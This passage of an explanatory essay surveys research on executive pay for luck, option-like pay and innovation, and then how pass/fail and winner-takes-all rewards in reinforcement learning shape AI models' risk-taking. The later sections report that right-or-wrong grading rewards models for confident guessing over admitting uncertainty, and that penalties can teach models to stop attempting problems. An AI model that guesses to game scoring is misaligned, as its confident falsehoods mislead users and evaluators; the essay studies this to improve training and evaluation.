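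Bertrand and Mullainathan suspected that many chief executives in effect set their own pay and are held back mainly by the fear of angering shareholders, who watch less closely in good years. They called this skimming. If so, pay for luck should be lower where shareholders watch more closely. Each additional shareholder who owned at least 5 percent of the company and sat on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33 percent, though only the larger figure, for accounting returns, was statistically significant. Tenure made no difference on boards with such a shareholder, but on boards without one, a chief executive with nine years in the job received about 35 percent more pay for luck, measured by accounting returns, than a new one.

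These comparisons are only suggestive, because companies with a large shareholder on the board differ from others in many ways.

### Are bad years treated like good ones?

Pay and the oil price moved in opposite directions in five of the oil study's 17 years, and each time the price fell while pay rose. *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (Garvey and Milbourn, 2003; journal version 2006) found a similar asymmetry more widely. Executives lost about 25 percent less pay from bad luck than they gained from good luck. A lucky gain of $1,000 in the company's value raised pay by 79 cents, and an unlucky loss of $1,000 lowered it by 60 cents.

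Such an asymmetry would work like an option on the industry. If luck is equally likely to add or remove $100 million, the executive gains $79,000 or loses $60,000, which averages to a gain of $9,500 without any effort. The average gain grows with the industry's volatility.

Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, disputed the claim that executives lose less from bad luck than they gain from good luck. They pointed out that this kind of test requires at least 17 choices, such as how to define the industry and whether to measure luck in dollars or percentages. They tried 205 combinations on data from 1992 to 2014, and fewer than 2 percent showed a significant asymmetry of this kind.

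A replication that followed Garvey and Milbourn's method as closely as possible did find an asymmetry, of 40 cents against 36. But it came entirely from the years up to 2001, and it disappeared when the largest 1 percent of companies each year were left out. The method multiplies each company's lucky return by its market value, so a few giant companies can dominate the result. The asymmetry, which most studies had treated as evidence that executives control their own pay, no longer looks like a reliable general finding.

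Daniel and colleagues agreed that executives are paid for luck. In their main estimate, each percentage point of return due to luck raised annual pay by about $13,000 at a typical company. The same estimate implies an increase of about $16,600 for each point that the market and industry don't explain, so boards filter out at most a modest part of luck. Daniel and colleagues also compared companies with strong and weak governance on six measures, and on four of them, estimated pay for good luck was higher at the better-governed companies. They weren't testing this difference, and they measured pay in dollars where Bertrand and Mullainathan used percentages, but the results give little support to the idea that poor governance is the main reason for pay for luck.

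### The tax windfalls of 2017

Industry luck is an imperfect test of skimming, because a booming industry might also change what an executive is worth or what she should do. *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (Andreani, Ellahie and Shivakumar, 2025) uses a purer kind of luck, the one-off gains and losses that companies reported after Congress cut the tax rate on their profits from 35 to 21 percent in 2017. A company that had postponed the tax on $1 billion of profit had recorded $350 million to pay later. After the cut it owed $210 million, so it reported a gain of $140 million. A company with unused past losses to set against future tax reported a loss, because those past losses were now worth less. Berkshire Hathaway reported a net benefit of $29 billion and Citigroup a loss of $22.6 billion.

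*Are CEOs Overpaid?*, the researchers' own summary, reports that chief executives of companies in the top quarter for such tax gains received 8.3 percent more pay than those in the bottom quarter, or about $330,000 for the median chief executive. There was no evidence that tax losses reduced the pay of other chief executives. The extra pay went mainly to chief executives whose companies had weak boards, few analysts, short-term investors or little press coverage. Finance chiefs received some of it, but other senior executives and ordinary employees did not. Companies that paid it did no better afterwards.

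The same law also ended the tax deduction for performance-based pay (Albuquerque, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *When the Tax Break Breaks*), so boards had another reason to change pay at about the same time. This could explain the result only if losing the deduction mattered more at poorly monitored companies with large tax gains.

The finding that boards rewarded gains but didn't punish losses seems to conflict with Daniel and colleagues' results. But they averaged over many years of ordinary market and industry movements, while a one-off tax loss is a separate line in the accounts that a friendly board can easily ignore. So skimming probably happens at companies where oversight is weak, even if it doesn't explain most pay for luck.

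### Why boards didn't index options

These studies mostly cover the pay a board awards in a given year, but the shares and options an executive already holds expose her to much more luck. Daniel and colleagues estimate that a lucky return of 25 percent adds about $326,000 to annual pay. In Carline and colleagues' sample, the average delta, or gain in wealth from a 1 percent rise in the share price, is about $602,000, so a 25 percent rise would add around $15 million. Indexing options would therefore remove far more luck than adjusting bonuses, but Bertrand and Mullainathan noted that companies rarely if ever indexed options.

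Accounting was one reason indexed options were rare. Before FAS 123R, companies could avoid recording an expense for at-the-money options only if the strike price was fixed. An indexed option's strike price moves with the index, so the company had to record the option's gain as an expense when the share outperformed the index. If the share rose from $100 to $150 while the strike price rose with the index to $110, the company recorded an expense of $40 per option. An ordinary option would have paid $50 with no recorded expense. FAS 123R made companies expense both kinds, but indexed options remained rare, so accounting can't be the whole explanation.

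American tax rules also favoured ordinary options over indexed ones. Until 2017, at-the-money options easily qualified for the exemption from the $1 million limit on deductions, because they paid out only if the share price rose after the grant. An indexed option can pay out after a fall, as in the example above, so a company would have needed to qualify it some other way, such as through a performance goal that shareholders had approved. Since 2005, the rules have also penalized executives with options whose strike price can fall below the grant-date share price.

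Executives had their own reason to prefer ordinary options, which are worth more than indexed ones. If the market's volatility is 15 percent and the company's share tends to move one-for-one with the market, an indexed option is worth about $27 under the assumptions that gave $41 for an ordinary option. An executive who received the same number of indexed options instead would lose about a third of the value.

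A board could make up for this by granting about 1,520 indexed options in place of 1,000 ordinary ones. This would cost shareholders the same, and the executive would gain about 25 percent more from each dollar she added to the share price through the company's own performance. But she would probably have to explain to shareholders why her grant was about 50 percent larger, and she would earn nothing from the options in a year when her company's shares rose only as much as other companies' shares.

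### Shares that depend on beating a peer group

Relative performance evaluation eventually spread through performance-vesting shares. Many of these awards depend on how a company's total shareholder return ranks against a peer group over three years. A typical plan pays nothing below the 25th percentile, half the target number of shares at the 25th, the full number at the median and up to double near the top.

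Suppose the executive's target is 1,000 shares and the company that rose by 20 percent in a market up 25 percent finishes at the 40th percentile. She receives 800 shares, worth $96,000 at $120 each. If the market had been flat and the company had lagged it by the same proportion, the same 800 shares would have been worth $76,800 at $96 each. Ranking companies filters luck out of the number of shares but not out of their price. The plan also creates a new threshold at the 25th percentile, and an executive whose company is just below it late in the period has a lot to gain from a gamble and very little to lose.

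Filtering out luck also depends on choosing peers that face the same luck. An oil driller compared with the whole stock market can finish near the top because oil prices rose, even if it did worse than every other driller. Ma, Shin and Wang found that companies that picked specific competitors filtered out shared movements well, while those that used a broad index left in a lot of avoidable luck.

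Boards also use peer groups to decide how much to pay. In *Inside the Black Box* (2010), Faulkender and Yang found that companies tended to choose highly paid peers, which helps to justify higher pay for their own chief executive. When peers are used to judge performance, there is a similar temptation to choose weak ones, which are easier to beat. Paying an executive for performance relative to competitors can also give her a reason to harm them, for example by starting a price war that costs her company money but costs them more. Gibbons and Murphy raised this concern in 1990, and it is one reason a board might reasonably choose not to filter out industry performance.

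### Defences of paying for luck

Some economists argue that owners should pay for industry luck so that executives respond to it. In a 2010 paper, Gopalan, Milbourn and Song modelled a chief executive who chooses how exposed her company is to its industry. Suppose her company has an oil business and a chemicals business, and she could expand either. If the board subtracts the oil price's effect on results when it sets her pay, she has no reason to work out whether oil is about to boom. They found that pay depended more on industry performance at companies whose chief executives had more freedom to change strategy, which fits their model.

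Bertrand and Mullainathan had already objected to this kind of argument. Their test measured the pay of the average oil chief executive, who by definition did no better than the industry average. Owners should reward a chief executive who foresaw an oil boom and drilled more than her competitors, but they could do so by comparing her with that average. So the need to reward good strategic choices can justify some pay for industry performance, but it doesn't easily explain why boards seem to filter so little of that performance out of pay.

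The other main defence of paying executives for luck is that it helps retain them. Oyer (2004), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, considered a company that finds it costly to keep renegotiating pay, and whose employees get better outside offers when the company is doing well. Suppose an executive earns $1 million and competitors would pay her $1.4 million in a boom and $700,000 in a slump. If her options gain enough value in the boom, she stays without a new contract, and she also stays when they lose value in the slump because she has no better offer.

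Oyer meant this to apply mainly to employees below the top ranks, who have little influence on the share price. In an example from Stanford GSB (2001), where Oyer taught, a new manager who creates $1 million of value for a very large company might gain less than a dollar through her options. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, rejected incentives as the reason for such plans and found that the data were consistent with retention.

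The evidence is more mixed for chief executives. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no significant link between an industry's returns and how often its chief executives left. When they measured performance by accounting returns, they also found the least pay for luck in the industries with the most turnover, which is the opposite of what the retention explanation predicts. But an executive may get a raise because she could leave, and if she stays, this wouldn't show up in turnover figures. Unvested equity seems to keep chief executives in their jobs, since many more left after companies let their options vest early.

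The symmetry that Daniel and colleagues found also fits the retention explanation, because outside offers should rise in good years and fall in bad ones. Retention could therefore plausibly explain much of the pay that follows industry luck, but it doesn't explain the extra pay that follows tax windfalls. A competitor has no reason to offer an executive more because her current employer's old tax bill has shrunk, and Andreani and colleagues found no systematic link between this extra pay and the need to keep talented chief executives.

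## Can convex pay that tolerates early failure encourage innovation?

Many new ideas fail however hard people work on them. If a manager could lose her bonus or her job over a failure, she may stick to what already works. An option limits part of that loss, so it could encourage innovation as well as recklessness. Whether it encourages innovation depends partly on when she is paid and what happens to her after a failure.

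### A known method and an untried one

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who attempts a job twice and can use either a known method or an untried one. The owner sees whether each attempt succeeds but not which method the worker used.

Suppose the known method succeeds 60 percent of the time in both periods, and the new one succeeds 50 percent of the time in the first. If the new method works, the worker learns that it is probably good, and it succeeds 90 percent of the time in the second period. If it fails, she goes back to the known method. Her overall chance of success in the second period after trying the new method is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 75 percent.

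Pay for success in the first period favours the known method, which is more likely to succeed then (0.60 against 0.50), while pay for success in the second period favours the new one (0.75 against 0.60). Over both periods the new method produces 1.25 successes on average and the known one 1.20, so the company is better off if she tries the new method. If its starting chance of success were p instead of 0.5, the new method would produce p + 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) successes on average, which is more than 1.20 when p is above about 46 percent.

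Suppose the known method takes no effort, but learning the new one takes effort that she would pay $100 to avoid. If she earns $1,000 for every success, trying the new method raises her average pay by only $50, so she doesn't try it. If she earns $1,000 only for success in the second period, trying it raises her average pay by $150, so she does. The company can add a salary to make up for the missing first bonus without changing her choice.

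The owner can do better still by looking at the order of the results.

| Results in the two periods | Chance with the known method | Chance with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 36% | 45% |
| Success, then failure | 24% | 5% |
| Failure, then success | 24% | 30% |
| Failure, then failure | 16% | 20% |

Manso's contract pays nothing to a worker who succeeds and then fails, because she has probably used the known method. It pays well for two successes, and also pays for a success after a failure so that a worker who fails early keeps working. In this example, two successes and an early failure are equally good evidence that she tried the new method, because each is 1.25 times as likely if she did. If the new method's starting chance of success were 48 percent, an early failure would be the better evidence. The owner might then do best to pay her for the failure itself,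 to draw her away from the known method. A worker who failed twice could earn more than one who succeeded and then failed.

Paying a worker for failure alone would reward her for doing nothing, so the contract must also reward later success. The owner has to promise that reward at the start. Short contracts that pay only for the current period either cost more or don't work. She also needs to know how the first attempt went, or she can't decide whether to switch back.

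Threatening to fire a manager after an early failure discourages her from coasting, but it also makes the known method more attractive because that method is less likely to fail. The threat helps if she is mainly tempted to coast, but if she is mainly tempted to play safe, the owner may do better to keep her on even when firing her would be cheaper.

Manso argued that a company could give its chief executive such a contract by combining four practices:

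- options with long vesting periods;
- repricing of those options after an early failure;
- a golden parachute, meaning a payment if the board dismisses her;
- some protection against shareholders who want to replace her.

Critics of executive pay object to most of these arrangements. The earlier argument against repricing was that an executive who expects it has less reason to avoid a fall in the share price. Manso replies that finding out whether an idea works may require accepting such a fall.

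The model allows only success or failure. Manso accepted that if a new method could immediately produce a spectacular success, the best contract might reward that too, but he expected this to matter less in practice because such successes are rare. If the owner can partly see which method the worker chose, she should also pay for that choice.

### A lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Each participant ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a recipe for the business district and said he had never tried another location. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe, so someone who moved there would probably earn less at first.

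Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to one of five pay schemes. The table shows how often participants chose a location other than the business district in the first ten periods, and how many were at the school in the last period.

| Pay | Early choices of another location | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last 10 periods | 82% | 80% |
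| The same, but the game ends after 10 periods if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ends early | 59% | 65% |

Participants who received a share of all profits mostly adjusted the old recipe. Those on a fixed wage explored more but less carefully, spending about 24 seconds on each decision, compared with about 30 in the other two original groups. Participants who earned nothing until the second half still made an effort in the first half. Although they received less pay on average, they had the highest average profit, at 111 francs (the game's currency) per period, compared with 102 for those on the fixed wage and 96 for those with a share of all profits.

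The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit. Participants could avoid being cut off by following the old recipe, so the threat gave them a reason not to explore. The evidence that a golden parachute helps is weaker. The last two figures in the right-hand column leave out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's location after ten periods, the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance.

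People might also take a pay scheme as a hint, since someone who earns nothing for ten periods may guess that she is supposed to experiment. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 new participants both schemes and rolled a die to assign one to each person. Of those with the delayed share, 69 percent ended at the school, compared with 39 percent of those with a share of all profits.

In a second experiment, 30 people had two chances to search for gold. Each time, they could stay at home for free, pay a little to search a mountain that yielded gold half the time, or pay more to search an uncertain mountain that either always had gold or never did. When the uncertain mountain had a 35 percent chance of having gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first if they were rewarded only for gold found in the second search, compared with 9 if they were rewarded for both searches. But when the chance was 5 percent,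 17 of the 30 stayed at home for the first search if only the second was rewarded, and their employer would have earned about a fifth less than by rewarding both. Rewarding only later success therefore works poorly when a new idea is unlikely to succeed.

These were short games with small stakes, and Ederer and Manso designed the lemonade stand so that exploring would pay off. A replication, registered as *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, started in March 2025.

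### Scientists with patient funders

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looked for the same effect in the careers of American biologists. Most of them depend on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which typically last three to five years, fund specific projects and are hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists for about five years and lets them change direction. Its first review is lenient, and scientists it drops receive two more years of funding.

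In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to abandon the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and it won him a share of the Nobel Prize in 2007. He later wrote that his funding would have ended if he hadn't produced strong results in time. Other scientists with the same grant may well have taken the advice.

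Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a group drawn from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prize winners whose records resembled those the HHMI scientists had before their appointment. They judged a paper's success by comparing its citations with those of other papers from the same year, because older papers have had more time to be cited.

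The HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the others and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The topics of their work were also newer and changed more after their appointment. They published 35 percent more papers that did worse than any they had written before, which Azoulay and colleagues took as a sign of riskier research. This is weak evidence, because the number of these papers grew no faster than the total number of papers. The larger share of highly cited papers is better evidence that they took more risks.

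HHMI chooses people it expects to do well, and it may have seen promise that their publication records didn't show. It also gives them generous budgets and a prestigious title, which could attract citations. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from patience.

### Options and patents

Companies offer a more direct but less controlled test of options. Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Managerial Risk-Taking Incentive and Firm Innovation*, used the rule that made companies expense options to estimate that a higher chief executive's vega leads to more innovation. They found that lower vega after the rule reduced both exploratory work and innovation in companies' core business. In Fox School of Business' *Is your company taking enough risks?* (2021), Mao said that the number and quality of patents had fallen.

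Biggerstaff, Blank and Goldie (2019) studied the same rule and concluded that options had no effect on innovation, according to Sinagl and Wang's *Recessions, Bank Distress & Managerial Incentives to Innovate* (2023). Because the two studies of the rule disagree and the rule was an imperfect experiment, it is uncertain whether losing options made companies less inventive.

*Motivating high‑impact innovation* found that options and golden parachutes were more strongly linked to exploratory projects than to improvements of existing technology, which fits Manso's model.

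Options for ordinary employees may matter too, since they do most of the inventing. Chang, Fu, Low and Zhang (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that companies that granted more of them were more innovative. The link was stronger when the options took longer to expire, when most employees received them, and when employees had less opportunity to leave the work to colleagues. They concluded that the options worked more by encouraging employees to take risks than by rewarding performance. But companies with promising research also have more reason to grant options to keep their engineers, which could explain part of the link.

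Most of these studies measure innovation by patents and their citations. Patent counts miss inventions that companies keep secret and include some trivial ones patented to obstruct competitors. Citations take years to accumulate, so recent patents look less important than they are. A change in how readily a company files patents can also look like a change in how much it invents. *Bringing Innovation to Fruition* instead counted trademarks for new products. These are closer to what customers can buy, but they miss inventions that improve a factory or an existing product.

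A prize contest avoids some of these problems. *The effects of prize structures on innovative performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2020) describes a contest run with a large life sciences company, which compared a single prize for the best entry with the same money split among the best ten. The single prize produced significantly more novel ideas, and the effect was much larger for teams than for individuals. This is some of the best evidence that a more lopsided payoff can encourage originality by itself. But the entrants risked only their time, whereas an executive can lose her job if a project fails.

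### Exploring and gambling

Manso's worker gains from trying the new method because she learns from the first result what to do next. If the new method had a 50 percent chance of success every time, trying it would teach her nothing. She would return to the known method for the second period, so pay for second-period success would give her no reason to try the new one first. An at-the-money option, however, also rewards risks that teach nobody anything, such as extra borrowing.

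The other difference is that executives can more easily manipulate the measure of their success. The computer calculated the lemonade stand's profits, and other scientists decided which papers to cite, but an executive has some control over the accounts and news that move her company's share price. The slower investment before vesting dates suggests that delaying pay may only postpone the temptation to manipulate them.

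Even without manipulation, the owners may not know why a project failed. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) explained that a project could fail because it was bold or because too little work went into it. Tolerating failure therefore weakens the incentive to work hard, while punishing it weakens the incentive to take risks.

It can also be hard to convince people that failure is acceptable. Manso describes an experiment at Bank of America, which set aside 25 branches for testing new services and told the team running the tests to expect 30 percent to fail. Only 10 percent failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that the team would lose the bank's support if too many tests failed.

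The experiments and the scientists' careers suggest that innovation depends mostly on a long horizon and protection from early dismissal, neither of which requires convex pay. The most successful lemonade sellers received a constant share of their later profits, and Ederer and Manso noted that a company could get a similar effect by granting managers more ordinary shares the longer they stay in the job.

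Options give an executive a long horizon only if she has to wait a long time before selling. Three-year vesting may be too short for developing a drug or a new aircraft. Options also don't protect her from dismissal, and unvested options make dismissal more costly for her, so Manso's contract needs a golden parachute or some job security too.

Options limit an executive's loss, but mainly when they are new, before an early success gives her a large gain to protect. Billings and colleagues added that a higher vega exposes an executive with little wealth elsewhere to more company-specific risk. New products create a lot of this risk, so options could discourage some executives from the projects a board hopes to encourage.

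## What do pass/fail and winner-takes-all rewards teach an AI agent about risk?

An executive's response to lopsided pay depends partly on her wealth and her tolerance for risk. An AI system has no personal wealth to protect, so the shape of its reward should matter more. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. They have the system attempt a task many times, score each attempt with a number called the reward, and adjust the system to behave more as it did in its high-scoring attempts.

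### Learning from scored attempts

Suppose a language model attempts a maths problem 16 times and gets it right four times. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each attempt's reward with that average. The right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences and uses them to adjust the numbers inside the model slightly, making the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

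In its simplest form, reinforcement learning maximizes only the average reward, as Dymetman (2026) explains in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. It is therefore neutral about risk in the reward, so a certain reward of 0.5 counts the same as an even chance of 0 or 1.

The manager with log utility in the earlier example either accepted both risky projects or refused both, depending on her pay. A perfectly trained system whose reward was the share price itself would accept the project that raised the average price from 100 to 105 and refuse the one that lowered it to 90. If its reward were instead the amount by which the price exceeds 100, like the payoff of an option, it would accept both. So any preference for variance comes from the formula that turns the outcome into a reward.

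### Two policies and seven rewards

Suppose an agent can follow either of two policies, or ways of behaving. Both produce normally distributed scores, with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 for policy A, and a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 for policy B. The table shows the average reward for each policy under seven rules. For pass/fail rules and contests, this is the chance of passing or winning.

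| What earns the reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 70 | 60 |
| Reaching 60 | 97.7% | 50% |
| Reaching 80 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Each point above 80 | 0.04 | 1.7 |
| Best score in ten attempts | 78 | 91 |
| Beating one rival that uses A | 50% | 31% |
| Beating nine rivals that use A | 10% | 19% |

A bar at 80 is two standard deviations above A's average but only one above B's, so B clears it seven times as often despite being worse on average. A bar at 60 is well below A's average, so A's consistency makes it more likely to pass. The two policies are equally likely to pass at about 73. A threshold reward therefore favours gambling when an agent would normally fall short and caution when it would normally pass. Companies close to a pay target have a similar incentive to finish just above it.

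The agent doesn't need to work any of this out. If it tries each policy 1,000 times with the bar at 80, about 23 of the A attempts and 159 of the B attempts will pass, so training will make B more common. If further training raised both averages by 15 points, A would pass 84 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and the same reward would then favour A.

When only the winner of a contest earns anything, an agent's best policy depends on how many rivals it has. The safer policy is better against one opponent, but against nine the winning score is likely to be high, so a riskier policy is better.

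Rewarding only the best of ten attempts also favours the gamble, which can be sensible. If a programmer asks for ten versions of a program and keeps the fastest, nine bad ones do little harm. But if the ten attempts are trades with real money, the losses matter too, and a reward based on the best trade leaves them out.

### Why guessing pays

A test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else has the same kind of floor as an option. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right is better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses L points, a model that is right with probability p scores p − L(1 − p) on average by answering, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent confident, and with a penalty of 3 points, only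 above 75 percent. Giving a quarter of a point for "I don't know" has a similar effect, because guessing then raises the model's average score only when it is more than 25 percent confident.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, used this reasoning to explain why language models keep producing confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. They imagined one model that never states a falsehood and admits when it is unsure, and another that is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. The second would score higher on most of the tests developers use to compare models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and MATH, that grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

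OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but a penalty of just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1 point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. The two models differ in more than how often they guess, so the table illustrates the scoring problem but doesn't show what caused the difference between them.

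Grading can't be the whole cause of hallucinations. Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, where some facts appear too rarely to learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong at that stage. They argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because developers optimize models for tests that reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the argument in a Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

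They propose changing how the main tests are scored, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave hundreds of others that reward guessing. OpenAI notes that the tests give developers a reason to build models that guess, though they don't directly cause hallucinations.

Developers also use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in training. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models on three hallucination tests. One model in each pair had extra training in reasoning, and these models hallucinated far more. This is limited evidence about the effect of the reward, because four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating the written reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-R1, and only two had themselves gone through large-scale reinforcement learning.

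Li and Ng also checked 200 questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and its less heavily trained counterpart got right. Most of the errors came from a false step in the reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer can't pick out. Their alternative reward scores each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise, then adds the average to the reward for the final answer. They report that this reduced hallucinations and improved accuracy in maths.

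### Penalties can teach a model not to try

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, penalizing wrong answers during training is the obvious remedy. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a model that had to solve maths problems within about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A right answer earned 1 point and an unfinished one earned nothing. The table shows results on 500 new problems. Attempts it doesn't list finished without a usable answer.

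| Reward for a wrong answer in training | Right | Wrong | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| −0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% |
| −1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% |

The larger penalty nearly halved the number of wrong answers, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 12 percentage points. The models trained with penalties more often kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens, which earned 0 instead of a possible −1.

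Before this training, about 73 percent of the model's submitted answers were right, well above the 50 percent break-even point, above which answering scores better on average than not finishing. Chen and Li explain that the break-even point applies to each problem separately. On a hard problem where the model is usually wrong, an unfinished attempt scores better than the group's average, so training makes unfinished attempts more likely.

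They also built a mathematical model of how this can stop learning. Suppose an AI model's attempts succeed 20 percent of the time at first, and it loses 1 point for each wrong answer. If it starts by attempting half of the problems, it gets enough practice to become accurate and ends up attempting all of them. If it starts by attempting a quarter, it eventually stops attempting any, and its success rate never rises above about 31 percent. The starting share that separates these two outcomes is 36 percent. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model always recovers. The threat of early termination similarly discouraged exploration among the lemonade sellers in Ederer and Manso's experiment.

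Chen and Li's solution is to train with the plain right-or-wrong reward and decide afterwards which answers to submit. They measure the probability the model assigned to the least likely tokens in its answer, and use a few hundred graded problems to choose a cutoff for submitting. On the 500 problems, this gave 33.9 percent right and 7.1 percent wrong, better on both counts than training with the 1-point penalty. On a harder set, it cut wrong answers from 30.3 to 5.8 percent but also cut right ones from 29.3 to 16.7 percent.

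The study covers only maths and two fairly small models, with one training run for each penalty. When the model had about 8,000 tokens for the harder problems, the version trained with the 1-point penalty kept more right answers after the same filtering. Still, the results suggest that developers should be careful about extending Kalai and colleagues' proposal from testing to training, because a penalty that makes a test fairer to a cautious model can stop a weak one from practising.

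### One right answer is as good as many

A right-or-wrong reward also gives a model nothing extra for keeping more than one way of solving a problem. Dymetman illustrates this with a model that can give five answers, three of them right. Before training, it gives the right ones 10, 22 and 18 percent of the time and each wrong one 25 percent of the time. If training only removed the wrong answers, the model would give the right ones in the same proportions as before, 20, 44 and 36 percent of the time.

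Training might produce an agent that nearly keeps those proportions and is right 93 percent of the time, or one that gives the third answer 88 percent of the time and is right 98 percent of the time. The second earns more reward, although it has lost almost all the variety.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which helps preserve variety. But high accuracy requires a small penalty, and a small enough penalty again favours the narrow model. Dymetman's argument is theoretical, but it fits what other researchers have found in trained models. The models become more accurate on a single attempt, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds falls, sometimes below that of the original model.

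### Training for the best attempts

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method, TailRL, that deliberately favours rare, very good results. It applies when the reward can take many values between 0 and 1. For each level t, let P(t) be the chance that an attempt scores above t. Then:

- Ordinary training maximizes the average of P(t) over all levels.
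- TailRL maximizes the average of log P(t) over all levels.

Because of the logarithm, raising the chance of reaching a hard level from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as raising the chance of reaching an easy one from 40 to 80 percent. In ordinary training, the second change would count 40 times as much as the first. Ramasubramanian and colleagues proved that TailRL amounts to improving the expected best of k attempts for every k, weighted by 1/k.

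In their most telling experiment, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to rewrite slow programs to run faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed relative to the original, so copying the original earned 1. Before training, 74.4 percent of attempts were incorrect, 23.5 percent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 percent were correct and faster.

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts are incorrect, three copy the original and one runs three times as fast. The average reward is 0.375. Ordinary training gives the fast program a weight of 2.625 and each copy 0.625, about a quarter as much. TailRL divides the credit for each level of reward among the attempts that reached it. The four correct programs share the credit up to 1, and the fast one gets all the credit above that. After subtracting the group's average credit, the fast program has a weight of 2.06 and each copy only 0.06.

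GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, soon trained the model to copy. More than 98 percent of its programs were correct, and the average reward settled just below 1. With TailRL, more programs failed, but the average reward reached 2.92. When the TailRL model made 1,024 attempts at each new problem, its best program was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

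The ordinary methods did worse even on the average reward, which they are meant to maximize. A risk-neutral objective can therefore produce cautious behaviour, because a model learns only from the attempts it makes. Once the model had almost stopped trying risky rewrites, it had little chance to learn that they earned more reward on average.

TailRL helped most when success was rare. In a maze task, ordinary training often failed when the model found the shortest path in as few as 0.01 percent of its initial attempts, but did about as well as TailRL when success was more common. In a test of clicking the right place on a computer screen, TailRL and RLOO did about equally well on a single attempt, but TailRL needed only four or eight attempts to match the success rate RLOO reached with 1,024. That helps if someone can check the attempts before using one, but much less if the agent's first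 attempt takes effect immediately.

### Training for the worst results

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It groups questions into bundles of five and scores each bundle from 0 to 5. An extra right answer counts most when the bundle's score is in the bottom fifth, less in the middle range, and nothing once the score is in the top fifth. This is the reverse of an option's payoff, because gains are capped and poor results carry more weight.

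On six difficult maths tests, a small model trained with RiskPO averaged 46.65 percent, compared with 43.87 for the best rival method and 40.41 for GRPO. Its largest gains over GRPO were on the AIME, an American maths contest with 30 problems a year, where it scored 33.3 percent on both the 2024 and 2025 problems, against 20 percent for GRPO. But each problem is worth 3.3 points, so it beat the best rival by only two problems in 2024 and one in 2025. On two easier tests, its lead over GRPO was smaller, with averages of 68.25 and 66.55 percent.

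Ren and colleagues also trained a model with the weights reversed, so that the best bundles counted most. This model was ahead for the first 50 training steps, but its accuracy on one test then rose only from 52 to 54 percent, while the risk-averse model's rose from 52 to 56 percent. Its answers also lost variety much faster than the risk-averse model's.

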